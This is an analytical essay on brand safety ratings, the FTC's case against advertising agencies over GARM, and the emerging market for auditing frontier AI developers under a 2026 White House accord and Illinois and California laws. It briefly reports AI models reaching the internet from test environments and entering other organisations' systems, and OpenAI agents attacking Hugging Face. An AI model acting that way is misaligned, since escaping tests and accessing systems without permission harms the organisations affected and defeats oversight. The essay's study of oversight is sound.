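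The FTC quotes several messages that suggest coordination. A vice president of the 4As said that "media agencies have to put competition aside" on brand safety. In October 2021 GARM's leader emailed the agencies about getting what they wanted from platforms and added, "The first rule of Fight Club is: You do not talk about Fight Club." In early 2022 agencies told one another how they were using NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news publishers, to decide where to run clients' advertisements.

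The most damaging allegation concerns how GARM defined misinformation. In November 2021 its leader suggested adding "willfully misleading" content to the definition and gave the conservative website Breitbart as an example. GARM adopted the change. If the FTC's account is fair, GARM widened a supposedly neutral category with a particular publisher in mind, which would also be a form of capture, by people inside the industry.

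But the agencies settled without a trial, so nobody has tested the FTC's account in court. WPP neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC chose which messages to quote, and the Fight Club line may have been a joke. The FTC claims in its complaint that conservative publishers suffered "dramatic declines" in advertising sales, but it gives no figures and does not separate GARM's effect from other causes.

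The FTC argues that the agreement hurt advertisers by giving them less choice. Yet the advertisers' trade association founded GARM, which suggests that at least some advertisers wanted a common standard. Before the agreement, the agencies had "separate views and vocabulary on harmful content". The FTC sees this as healthy competition, but a platform dealing with all six agencies might have faced six conflicting sets of rules.

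### The argument that officials punished unwelcome judgments

On 20 May 2025 the FTC demanded documents from NewsGuard and from Media Matters, the watchdog that had found advertisements beside antisemitic posts on X. The demand to Media Matters covered its methods, its research data and its records on 13 other organisations that track or rate websites.

The demand sent to NewsGuard contained 31 requests and went back to 2018, the year the company was founded. NewsGuard handed over 41,183 pages. It said its legal costs had exceeded 28 per cent of its revenue from the brand safety services under investigation.

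The timing and wording of the demand to Media Matters made judges suspicious. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, recounts in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) that Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, promised in November 2024 to stand up to "the radical left" and investigate advertiser boycotts. Ten days later he was named the next chairman. The demand also omitted the legally required explanation of the suspected violation.

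A district judge blocked the demand in August 2025. She called the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. In October the appeals court voted 2–1 to leave her order in place. The majority accepted that the FTC had probably retaliated against Media Matters for its article, but stressed that its ruling was preliminary and depended on unusual facts.

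Because of the demand, Media Matters had already refrained from reporting on how the Omnicom merger conditions limited speech, and some groups it used to work with had cut off contact.

The FTC denies retaliating against anyone. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson wrote that the demand to NewsGuard was one of 17 still outstanding in the inquiry, that legal costs are a normal part of any investigation, and that NewsGuard had not shown that it had changed what it published. He described his earlier remarks about NewsGuard as statements of enforcement priorities.

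The number of demands is a reasonable point in the FTC's favour, because they also went to agencies and trade associations, which any investigation of collusion would need to question. But a broad investigation can still target one kind of judgment. The FTC also let two of the six agencies merge, which, even with conditions, is an odd remedy for too little competition among them.

Within about a week of the April 2026 settlements, the FTC withdrew its data demands to Media Matters, NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, another rater of news sites (Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026)). The FTC said the settlements had resolved the issues behind its demand to NewsGuard. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had made its situation worse, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media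 ratings*. This is plausible, since the ban covers the use of "journalistic standards" set by a third party, which closely describes NewsGuard's product.

### What the courts have decided

| Dispute | Outcome | What it settled |
|---|---|---|
| X against the WFA and advertisers | Judge dismissed it in March 2026; parties settled in July | X had not shown an antitrust injury |
| Rumble, a video platform, against the WFA, WPP and others | Judge dismissed it, but Rumble may refile | Rumble sued in the wrong court and failed to state a claim |
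| Texas and Missouri's demands to Media Matters | Courts blocked both by late 2024 | The states had probably retaliated; preliminary |
| FTC's demand to Media Matters | Judge blocked it in August 2025; parties settled in May 2026 | The FTC had probably retaliated; preliminary |
| NewsGuard against the FTC | Judge refused an injunction in April 2026; NewsGuard appealed | NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm |
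| FTC and states against the agencies | Court approved settlements in 2026 | The agencies must follow the orders; no ruling on whether they colluded |

Judges have since heard NewsGuard's appeal and questioned its lawyer about the harm the company had suffered (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

No court has held a trial on whether the agencies' shared standard was illegal, or reached a final judgment on whether the FTC retaliated against its critics. The agencies may have broken antitrust law, and officials may also have pursued them because they disliked how the agencies judged conservative news.

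### A single target

GARM made brand safety ratings easier to compare, but it also gave opponents a single organisation to target. Congress could demand GARM's emails, and X could name GARM's parent association as the organiser of a boycott. If each agency had kept its own rules, X would have had to find other evidence of an agreement.

GARM's standards stayed in use for a while after it closed. Four days after the closure, WPP's media-buying company told business partners that it would continue to follow them. Other companies and trade groups were more cautious. Dentsu joined a research project that was publicly described as continuing GARM's work, then withdrew after the House committee looked into it. In October 2024, an executive at a trade association wrote that the industry had agreed to wait until after the election "to see where the political chips fall". By February 2026, the 4As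 said that brand safety was not a focus of its current plans.

The agencies' orders make a "misinformation" rating harder for DoubleVerify and IAS to sell, even though the FTC's complaint does not name either vendor and the orders do not bind them. The largest agencies can no longer apply such a rating unless a client asks. A vendor might respond by dropping the category, narrowing its definition or showing the results only to clients who request them. Outsiders would then find it harder to tell whether misinformation had declined or the vendor had stopped counting it.

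GARM also put politically disputed categories in the same standard as piracy and spam, so its closure ended its work on all of them. An AI standard that covered both political bias and help with building weapons would run the same risk. If separate bodies ran separate standards for the two, tests of whether a model helps with building weapons would be more likely to continue through a political dispute over bias.

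## The AI evaluation and assurance market in 2026

In 2026, the White House asked leading AI companies to hire outside auditors. Illinois passed a law that requires the largest developers to buy an audit every year, and California began to regulate the auditors. In the same year, the FTC stopped advertising agencies from applying some private ratings by default. Many kinds of firm could audit AI companies. The UK government has counted 524 firms that supply AI assurance in Britain, 84 of which specialise in it.

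### Who sells AI evaluation and assurance

| Type of seller | Examples | What it provides | Who mostly pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluators | METR, Transluce | Research and tests on the most capable models | Donors |
| Commercial testers | Gray Swan, Irregular | Attacks on models and tests of their safeguards | Developers |
| Accounting and certification firms | Schellman | Reports and certificates on a company's controls | The company under assessment |
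| Insurers | AIUC, Armilla | Cover for losses that AI systems cause | The policyholder |
| Trust and safety vendors | DoubleVerify, IAS | Checks on content and on advertisements in chatbots | Advertisers and platforms |

When a commercial tester attacks a model, the test counts as assurance only if someone other than the developer, such as an investor or a regulator, receives the result.

The market has two kinds of customers. A handful of companies train the most capable models, known as frontier models, and few firms can test these for dangers such as helping users build biological weapons. Many more businesses build products on those models and want to convince their own customers that the products are safe.

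The second group often already buys SOC 2 reports on its security controls. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC (the AI Underwriting Company) want to extend these reports to AI. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes their joint offering, which pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification to a standard called AIUC-1. The certification adds technical tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which assessors repeat every quarter. Quarterly testing is a clear improvement on a yearly check, provided that assessors do it, since TRUSTe promised yearly reviews and skipped more than 1,000 of them.

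AIUC sells insurance, and the standard is named after it. If it insures products that hold the certificate, a lax standard will cost it money, just as a bad approval costs Riskified money. But AIUC also needs enough companies to pass, or it will have few customers to insure.

Trust and safety vendors know how to judge huge quantities of content, and some British ones already score language models for safety. Their experience helps them test whether a chatbot produces hate speech, but is much less help in testing whether it could break into a bank's computers.

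### What developers let evaluators see

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products. An outsider with an ordinary account can discover that a model answers a dangerous question, but not what the developer's own tests showed or how the company uses models it has not released. Public information also rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether the results apply more widely, or whether somebody softened or withheld the bad ones.

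Developers sometimes let evaluators see private information, usually under a contract negotiated separately each time, and the public rarely sees the terms. The developer can substantially influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Readers of a favourable evaluation therefore often can't tell whether the developer paid for it or had a right to review it before publication.

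Donor funding solves only part of this problem. A non-profit evaluator has no fee to lose, but it still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. DoubleVerify and IAS similarly depend on social media platforms for data, although advertisers pay most of their fees.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have secure access to a model's internals, its training process, the company's records of how it uses computing power and makes decisions, and its staff. They also want auditors to assess the whole company, because a model can pass every test while the company stores it on a poorly protected computer. Tests of the public product can also miss risks from a more capable model that employees already use.

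Even with full access, assessors would struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they want to measure, a task that the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls "notoriously difficult." For example, if a model fails to help a tester plan a cyberattack, it may lack the skill, or the tester may have written a poor prompt.

### Four levels of assurance

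*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how much confidence to place in it.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly assesses a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
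| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Accountants offer two levels of assurance, limited and reasonable, which depend on how much work the practitioner does. The AALs also depend on how much the auditor has to rely on what the company says. An auditor could work carefully for months at AAL-1 and still miss a danger that the company had hidden.

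The finding that the best current work reaches only the lowest level is credible, partly because evaluators helped write the paper. Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, AIUC and the testing company UL Solutions, though not every author endorses every claim. People who sell or carry out assessments have no obvious reason to understate their quality, but they do have an interest in the paper's recommendations, which would create much more work for them.

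The paper also warns that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. It proposes that findings lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as a company's governance, from time to time and use automated monitoring for those that change quickly. They would also carry out an extra review after a new release or a serious incident.

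### Why few companies buy assurance

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, says in *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* that demand for independent assurance is weaker than its value would justify. It finds that buyers seek assurance because of regulation, legal liability or the expectations of their market. Better assurance would also attract more buyers, but new firms need paying customers to fund the improvements.

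Liability can also discourage buyers. Cooley (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that an audit report could become evidence in a lawsuit or a "roadmap" for regulators. It suggests that developers review the role of legal privilege when preparing for audits. Privilege lets a company keep some communications with its lawyers secret. When FTI audited X under the DSA, X withheld material it considered privileged.

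A company that finds a serious fault through a voluntary audit and does not fix it may do worse in court than a competitor that never looked. A law requiring both companies to buy an audit would remove this disadvantage.

Insurance may eventually bring in more buyers, because an insurer can demand an audit before it sells a policy or charge less to a company that passes one. But the Partnership on AI expects this to take time. Insurers need good assurance before they can judge AI risks well, so they cannot create the assurance market on their own. Insurance also mainly covers legal liability, so it gives a company little reason to prevent harms for which nobody could successfully sue.

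Some insurers have also asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on these requests quickly. A company that assumes its ordinary policy covers AI has little reason to buy separate AI cover, or the audit that might come with it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies developing frontier models should set up:

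1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

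The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, so the accord may create less new business for auditors than it seems to.

The third layer is also vague. As Desai points out, the accord does not define who may carry out the assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep its promise by hiring a demanding auditor with access to everything, or by giving a narrow task to the firm that designed its controls. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who qualifies, but the criticism is correct. X's two DSA auditors show how differently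 two firms can treat the same client.

The external auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own directors. Directors have good reasons to want bad news early, but none of the four layers involves telling customers or the public.

Some experts doubted that the companies would police themselves effectively. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. But Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety.

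The accord also calls for companies to prevent their models from hacking into systems or accessing them in unintended ways. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed test incidents. Outside evaluators therefore need secure facilities as well as good tests, and may want insurance in case a model gets out of the test environment during an evaluation.

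The six companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Six advertising agencies did something similar through GARM, and the FTC later sued over it. President Trump signed the AI companies' agreement, which presumably makes a similar case unlikely while he is in office.

### What the new state laws require

Illinois and California have written more detailed rules than the White House, though only Illinois requires anyone to buy an audit.

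| | Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | California's SB 813 | California's AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Large developers must buy a yearly audit | The state can designate expert auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs) | Auditors must register to do certain audits |
| Main date | Audits begin in January 2028 | Criteria due by January 2028 | Registry due by January 2029 |
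| Can the audited company pay? | Yes, if the payment does not depend on the result | Yes, at reasonable market rates and on the same condition | Yes, if the payment is reasonable |
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No dependence on the audited company or control by it | No relationship likely to impair objectivity, and no auditing of one's own work |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | No specific right | No specific right, but the auditor must report gaps |
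| Who receives the audit report? | The public and state officials, with redactions | No specific rule | The audited company |

All three laws allow the audited company to pay its auditor. Each either bans fees that depend on a good result or limits the fee to reasonable compensation. But none stops a company from switching auditors after a bad result, which was how drivers put pressure on garages in New York.

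### Compulsory audits in Illinois

The Illinois legislature passed its law by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to MeriTalk. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 7 July 2026. Cooley notes that California and New York had already passed laws on frontier models, but that neither requires an independent audit.

The audit rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but a developer that found a more efficient training method could build an equally capable model and stay below the threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* avoids this problem by defining a frontier system as one whose performance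 is no more than a year behind the best, although someone would then have to decide how to measure performance.

The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the part of the law on safety frameworks. A framework is the developer's published plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The developer writes the plan and sets the thresholds for when a model counts as dangerous, so a company could pass by perfectly following a weak plan. Facebook's accuracy scores for moderators had the same weakness.

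The same part of the law could make the audit more demanding, because it also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the developer is following its framework. An auditor who takes this prohibition seriously would have to test some of the developer's safety claims, as well as read its documents. But the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it does not specify how much testing the auditor must do, whereas the DSA at least requires reasonable assurance.

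The law also does not clearly require outside testing of the models. Cooley lists the use of third-party evaluators among the framework's requirements, but the law only requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" using third parties to assess risks. When it releases a model, the developer must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers that hired none would apparently have to disclose that, so they might hire one to avoid embarrassment.

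#### Access and secrecy

The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes, so it doesn't have to rely on the developer's goodwill to get them. However, the law does not expressly mention interviews with staff or tests on the model, and developers and auditors may disagree about whether "materials" includes these.

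A developer may also restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and prevent it from taking material away. Developers have good reason to do this, because stolen information about a frontier model could be dangerous. But an auditor's notes are the main evidence of whether it did the work properly. If the developer keeps them, an outside reviewer may be unable to check the audit without the developer's help.

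Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can ask to see the report itself, but the developer may still redact it. The developer must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as it safely can.

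Regulators may therefore not see the passage they most need, such as a description of a security flaw. But an official who reads the explanations could at least notice that a developer had removed most of a section on its internal controls.

#### Choosing and changing the auditor

An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. It does not need accreditation or a licence. A developer that bought an evaluation firm could not use that firm for this audit, because neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

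The law does not define "financial interest", however. An auditor that owned shares in the developer would clearly have one, but it is less clear whether an auditor that earned millions from advising the developer on other matters would. The DSA, by contrast, has an explicit rule on auditors selling related services.

A developer can also change its auditor every year, as X did after a critical audit, or keep the same one indefinitely. This is more worrying because there are few clients. If the six companies in the White House accord were the only customers and three audit firms shared them equally, each firm would have two clients, and losing one would cost it half its income from this work.

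Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those are 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. By comparison, X's first fine under the DSA was €120 million. The embarrassment of a published audit may be a stronger incentive for a large developer to comply than the fine.

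### Registered auditors in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text of SB 813, which requires the state's Government Operations Agency to work out how to designate auditors as IVOs, which nobody has to hire, and how to suspend or remove them for conflicts of interest, false statements or poor work.

Companies may hire an auditor mainly to help their defense if they are sued. If someone sues a company over harm that its AI caused, the court can consider the company's audit under one of the standards identified under the law, though the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

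CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version of the bill under which a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have given developers a powerful reason to buy certificates, and also a reason to look for the easiest certifier, much as some websites wanted TRUSTe's badge. The final version creates weaker demand for certificates and gives less protection to a company with a poor one.

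AB 1405 governs a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test that a developer buys out of curiosity, or to reassure an investor, appears to fall outside this definition. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the law more broadly, as a ban on unregistered AI audits in general.

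California's frontier AI law does not require audits, so the registry may have little to regulate at first. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, the aim was to identify reliable auditors in case the law later requires audits. Setting up the registry before requiring audits is sensible, since the first DSA auditors had to start work without settled criteria. But the first compulsory audits in Illinois will begin a year before California's registry has to open.

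#### Rules for registered auditors

Registered auditors may not assess systems or processes that they materially helped to design or run. People may not take part in an audit if they worked for the audited company in the past 12 months in a job closely connected with the subject of the audit. Auditors also may not look for a job with the company during the audit.

Earlier versions of the bill also banned auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped that ban. An auditor can now join the company immediately after finishing the audit, as long as the two sides did not discuss the job beforehand. A strict ban would have made it harder to recruit from the small group of people who understand frontier models. Without one, auditors may still hesitate to offend a company where they hope to work.

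The audit report must describe any part of the agreed scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in the auditor's access. A similar list of the pages their vendor had not read could have helped brand safety customers. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the audited company, so the people who rely on the audit may never see the list of gaps.

The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence, competence and reporting if they follow their profession's standards, which include the AICPA's code of conduct, and if the report covers the required subjects. This avoids giving accountants two sets of rules for the same job. It also gives weight to the standards of a professional body that is promoting an AI assurance product. Accountants' standards require professional competence and due care, but nobody has shown that they are strict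 enough for AI.

Registration could be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported that an earlier version of the bill would cost the state an estimated $5 million to $10 million a year. Fees cannot exceed the reasonable cost of running the system. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the full estimate, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a small research group might not be able to.

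### Who supported and opposed the California bills

Some supporters stood to gain business. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of the bill, and a Fathom employee co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, sent its chief executive to testify for AB 1405. Rules like these may benefit an audit firm by making customers trust auditors more and by keeping out cheaper competitors.

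Other supporters had no such obvious interest. Oakland Privacy, a privacy group, and the Transparency Coalition supported AB 1405. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment organisation, backed both bills.

Industry associations, including TechCA, opposed AB 1405 in 2025. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, opposed SB 813 on several grounds in a letter written two weeks before Newsom signed it. Legislators had already removed a planned state commission on AI safety and stated that audits would be voluntary.

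- California was creating official auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit.
- An applicant does not have to show a minimum amount of experience, hold accreditation or prove that its methods work.
- California's criteria could come to differ from international standards.
- The bill does not explain how a standard becomes "identified", although this could matter in court.
- Companies might feel forced to buy audits to protect themselves from lawsuits.

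The second objection is the strongest. The agency must consider an applicant's expertise and independence, but the law sets no minimum for either. The state will publish a notice that it does not endorse any AI system, but customers may still take an official title as a sign of quality, just as website visitors assumed TRUSTe's badge covered more than TRUSTe had checked.

The fear of lawsuits also has some basis. The final law rules out liability based solely on failing to follow a standard, but it leaves open whether a court may count the lack of an audit against a company. Supporters of audits might welcome this uncertainty, since it gives companies a reason to buy audits.

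The Alliance would prefer companies to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own systems. These methods are cheaper and can work well inside a careful company, but they do not help an outsider judge whether the company is careful.

SB 813 requires the agency to set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology best, but their employers may later pay for audits under the standards these groups help choose.

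### What other governments are considering

California may go further. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that Newsom asked a group of experts to consider standards for an adequate audit and to advise by November on whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to let evaluators work inside their companies. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for independent evaluators to be held to standards. Evaluators inside a company would see far more than those who read a redacted report, but they would also spend every day with the people they assess.

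Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors, which legislators could consider in early 2027. Cooley describes parts of the EU's AI Act as similar to the California and New York laws, in that developers mainly have to assess and disclose their own risks. Certain high-risk AI systems in the EU must also pass conformity assessments, which check them against the law's requirements. Vietnam requires audits and independent tests of high-risk systems before companies deploy them.

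The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated June, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. A federal law could replace the Illinois audits in practice, because Illinois will let developers comply with its law by following federal rules that it considers equivalent, provided those rules require independent audits at least as strict as its own. The White House accord would not be enough, because it is not legally binding on developers.

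## What the cases predict for AI assurance, and where the comparison fails

| Case | Who pays? | Who relies on the verdict? | What can the vendor see? | Who checks the vendor? | Who bears the loss from an error? | Who can punish an unwelcome finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced content moderation | Platform | Platform and its users | Posts in its queue | Platform | Users | Platform |
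| Brand safety verification | Mostly advertisers | Advertisers | Open web pages, plus whatever data social media platforms supply | Customers with little data, and outside researchers | Advertisers and wrongly rated publishers | Advertisers, and platforms that supply data |
| Detection of fake traffic | Mostly advertisers | Advertisers | Technical signals from each view | Media Rating Council, for accredited products | Advertisers | Advertisers |
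| Privacy seals | Certified website | Visitors | Mostly the website's description of itself | FTC, years later | Visitors | Certified website |
| Payment fraud guarantees | Shop | Shop | Order details and past orders from many shops | Shop, by counting chargebacks | Vendor for bad approvals, shop and customer for wrong refusals | Shop |
| Audits under the DSA | Platform | European Commission and the public | Data and premises, with gaps in practice | European Commission, through its own investigations | Users | Platform |
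| Political pressure on brand safety standards | Advertisers and agencies | Advertisers and agencies | Published content | No single body | Publishers and advertisers | Government officials and X |

In every case somebody, usually the paying customer, could punish the vendor for an honest answer. Only the fraud guarantee made the vendor pay directly for its own mistakes, and it covered only bad approvals.

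Who pays a vendor or auditor explains less about the quality of its work than critics of the auditee-pays model might expect. Advertisers had no obvious reason to want lenient brand safety ratings, yet their vendors missed pages with racial slurs in the title. Platforms choose and pay their DSA auditors, but the auditors still gave most platforms negative opinions. How soon somebody discovers a mistake seems to matter more. Riskified usually finds out within 90 days that it approved a thief's order, whereas an advertiser may never find out that its vendor missed a bot.

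The cases support six predictions about AI assurance, though some have much better evidence than others.

### Laws and contracts will create most of the demand

Frontier developers will buy deep audits mostly because a law or a government contract requires them. Platforms buy DSA audits because they must, while BBBOnline's strict but voluntary privacy seal attracted too few websites to survive. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues note that in product testing, commercial incentives can persuade manufacturers to use independent laboratories, but full participation has often required a legal mandate.

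Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* distinguishes narrow assurance, which companies already buy because it helps them sell products, from tests for dangers that may arrive only with later models. Those tests have few natural customers, so they depend on grants, state contracts and regulation. This fits the present market, in which METR gets most of its funding from donors and Schellman is funded by paying clients.

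The prediction holds only if the law requires checks by private firms. Under SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies can then verify their claims, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). This arrangement could produce good information without giving private auditors any customers.

The prediction would look wrong if developers too small to be covered by the Illinois law commissioned equally deep audits and published them. They might, because *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* reports that business customers told Fathom they need independent assurance they can point to.

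### Quick, narrow certificates will outsell thorough ones

TRUSTe's seal outlasted BBBOnline's stricter one, and the Better Business Bureau's lightly checked "reliability" seal had about 80 times as many members as its privacy seal. AI customers may be no better at telling certificates apart. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said she has to help every client define what good performance means, so two certified products may have passed quite different tests.

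Bogen (2025) argues in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that vague terms enable "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores real risks. The allegations against Delve describe an extreme case of this. According to deepdelver, Delve called itself the fastest compliance platform and achieved that speed partly by skipping major requirements.

A legal mandate can have the same problem. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

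All this assumes that buyers treat certificates as interchangeable. A bank that reads the scope of each report might pay more for a better one. AIUC-1, which includes quarterly technical tests, could show whether buyers do this. If it outsells cheaper certificates that cover only a company's paperwork, the TRUSTe case was a poor guide for AI assurance.

### Developers' control of access will shape the findings

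Brand safety vendors rely on social media platforms for data, and X withheld material from its DSA auditor. Frontier developers have even more control over what evaluators can access. Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks for an assessment and often get only days, according to Brundage and colleagues. They rarely if ever see a model's training data or internals. Sometimes the developer updates the model during the test, which makes the earlier results useless.

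The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes that developers may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The technical reason is sound, since testing a half-finished model may reveal little about the final one, but this leaves the developer to decide what counts as meaningful.

Evaluators may also need the developer's help to afford the work. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR did this work with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. An evaluator that cannot afford its next investigation without the developer's help has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, though the credits did not necessarily soften METR's findings.

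An assessor who gets too little access also has to decide how to score the developer. Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the dilemma in notes on the forum LessWrong. If the assessor makes a best guess, a developer with unusually bad practices gets a better score by hiding them. If the assessor marks developers down for secrecy, the score is no longer a best guess, and the developer can tell people that the assessor has no idea what is going on. AI Lab Watch, which grades AI companies, gave Google a poor security rating because Google had disclosed little. Some Google DeepMind employees then said they found the ratings less credible.

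*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' conflicts of interest and the access they had, so readers often can't take these into account.

The prediction depends on developers being able to refuse access with few consequences, which will become harder in Illinois in 2028. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings, though the company could redact some kinds of information. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

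Outsiders could test the prediction by comparing evaluators over several model releases. If evaluators who publish harsh findings get as much access to the next model as those who publish mild ones, developers' control matters less than the vendor cases suggest.

### Outsiders will expose failures, but most clients will stay

Adalytics, Edelman and the French researcher Paul Bouchaud all found faults that the paid checkers had missed or left alone. Most of the checkers' customers stayed. DoubleVerify kept more than 95 per cent of the revenue it earned from existing customers in the year of the image-hosting scandal.

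Delve is a counterexample. After the allegations, clients including Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced they were moving to competitors, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Delve disputes the allegations and says its reports looked alike because they used standard industry templates.

Delve's clients had a better reason to leave than DoubleVerify's customers did. They needed certificates that would convince their own customers, and a certificate that nobody trusts can't do that. DoubleVerify's customers could still point to its well-known name, even if its filter was mediocre.

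A narrower and safer prediction is that AI companies will probably stay with an evaluator that misses a fault, as long as its name still reassures people. If an evaluator lost most of its clients over an honest mistake, that would be evidence against this prediction.

Exposure also depends on whether outsiders can examine the product. Anyone can open a wiki page or question a public chatbot, but outsiders cannot test a model that a developer uses only internally. Evidence may then have to come from a whistleblower or an accident.

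### Companies with an interest in the results will buy evaluators

Platforms and larger vendors bought most of the surviving start-ups that sold moderation classifiers, and Nielsen now owns DoubleVerify. There has already been a similar deal in AI testing. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software searches AI systems for security weaknesses, and would build the technology into its own platform for AI agents. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use it.

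Promptfoo's founders promise to keep the software open source and to keep serving customers. Open code is a safeguard because users can inspect the tests. Promptfoo also mainly sold tools to developers, so OpenAI didn't buy an auditor whose opinions the public relied on. But a company that uses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's will now use a test that OpenAI owns.

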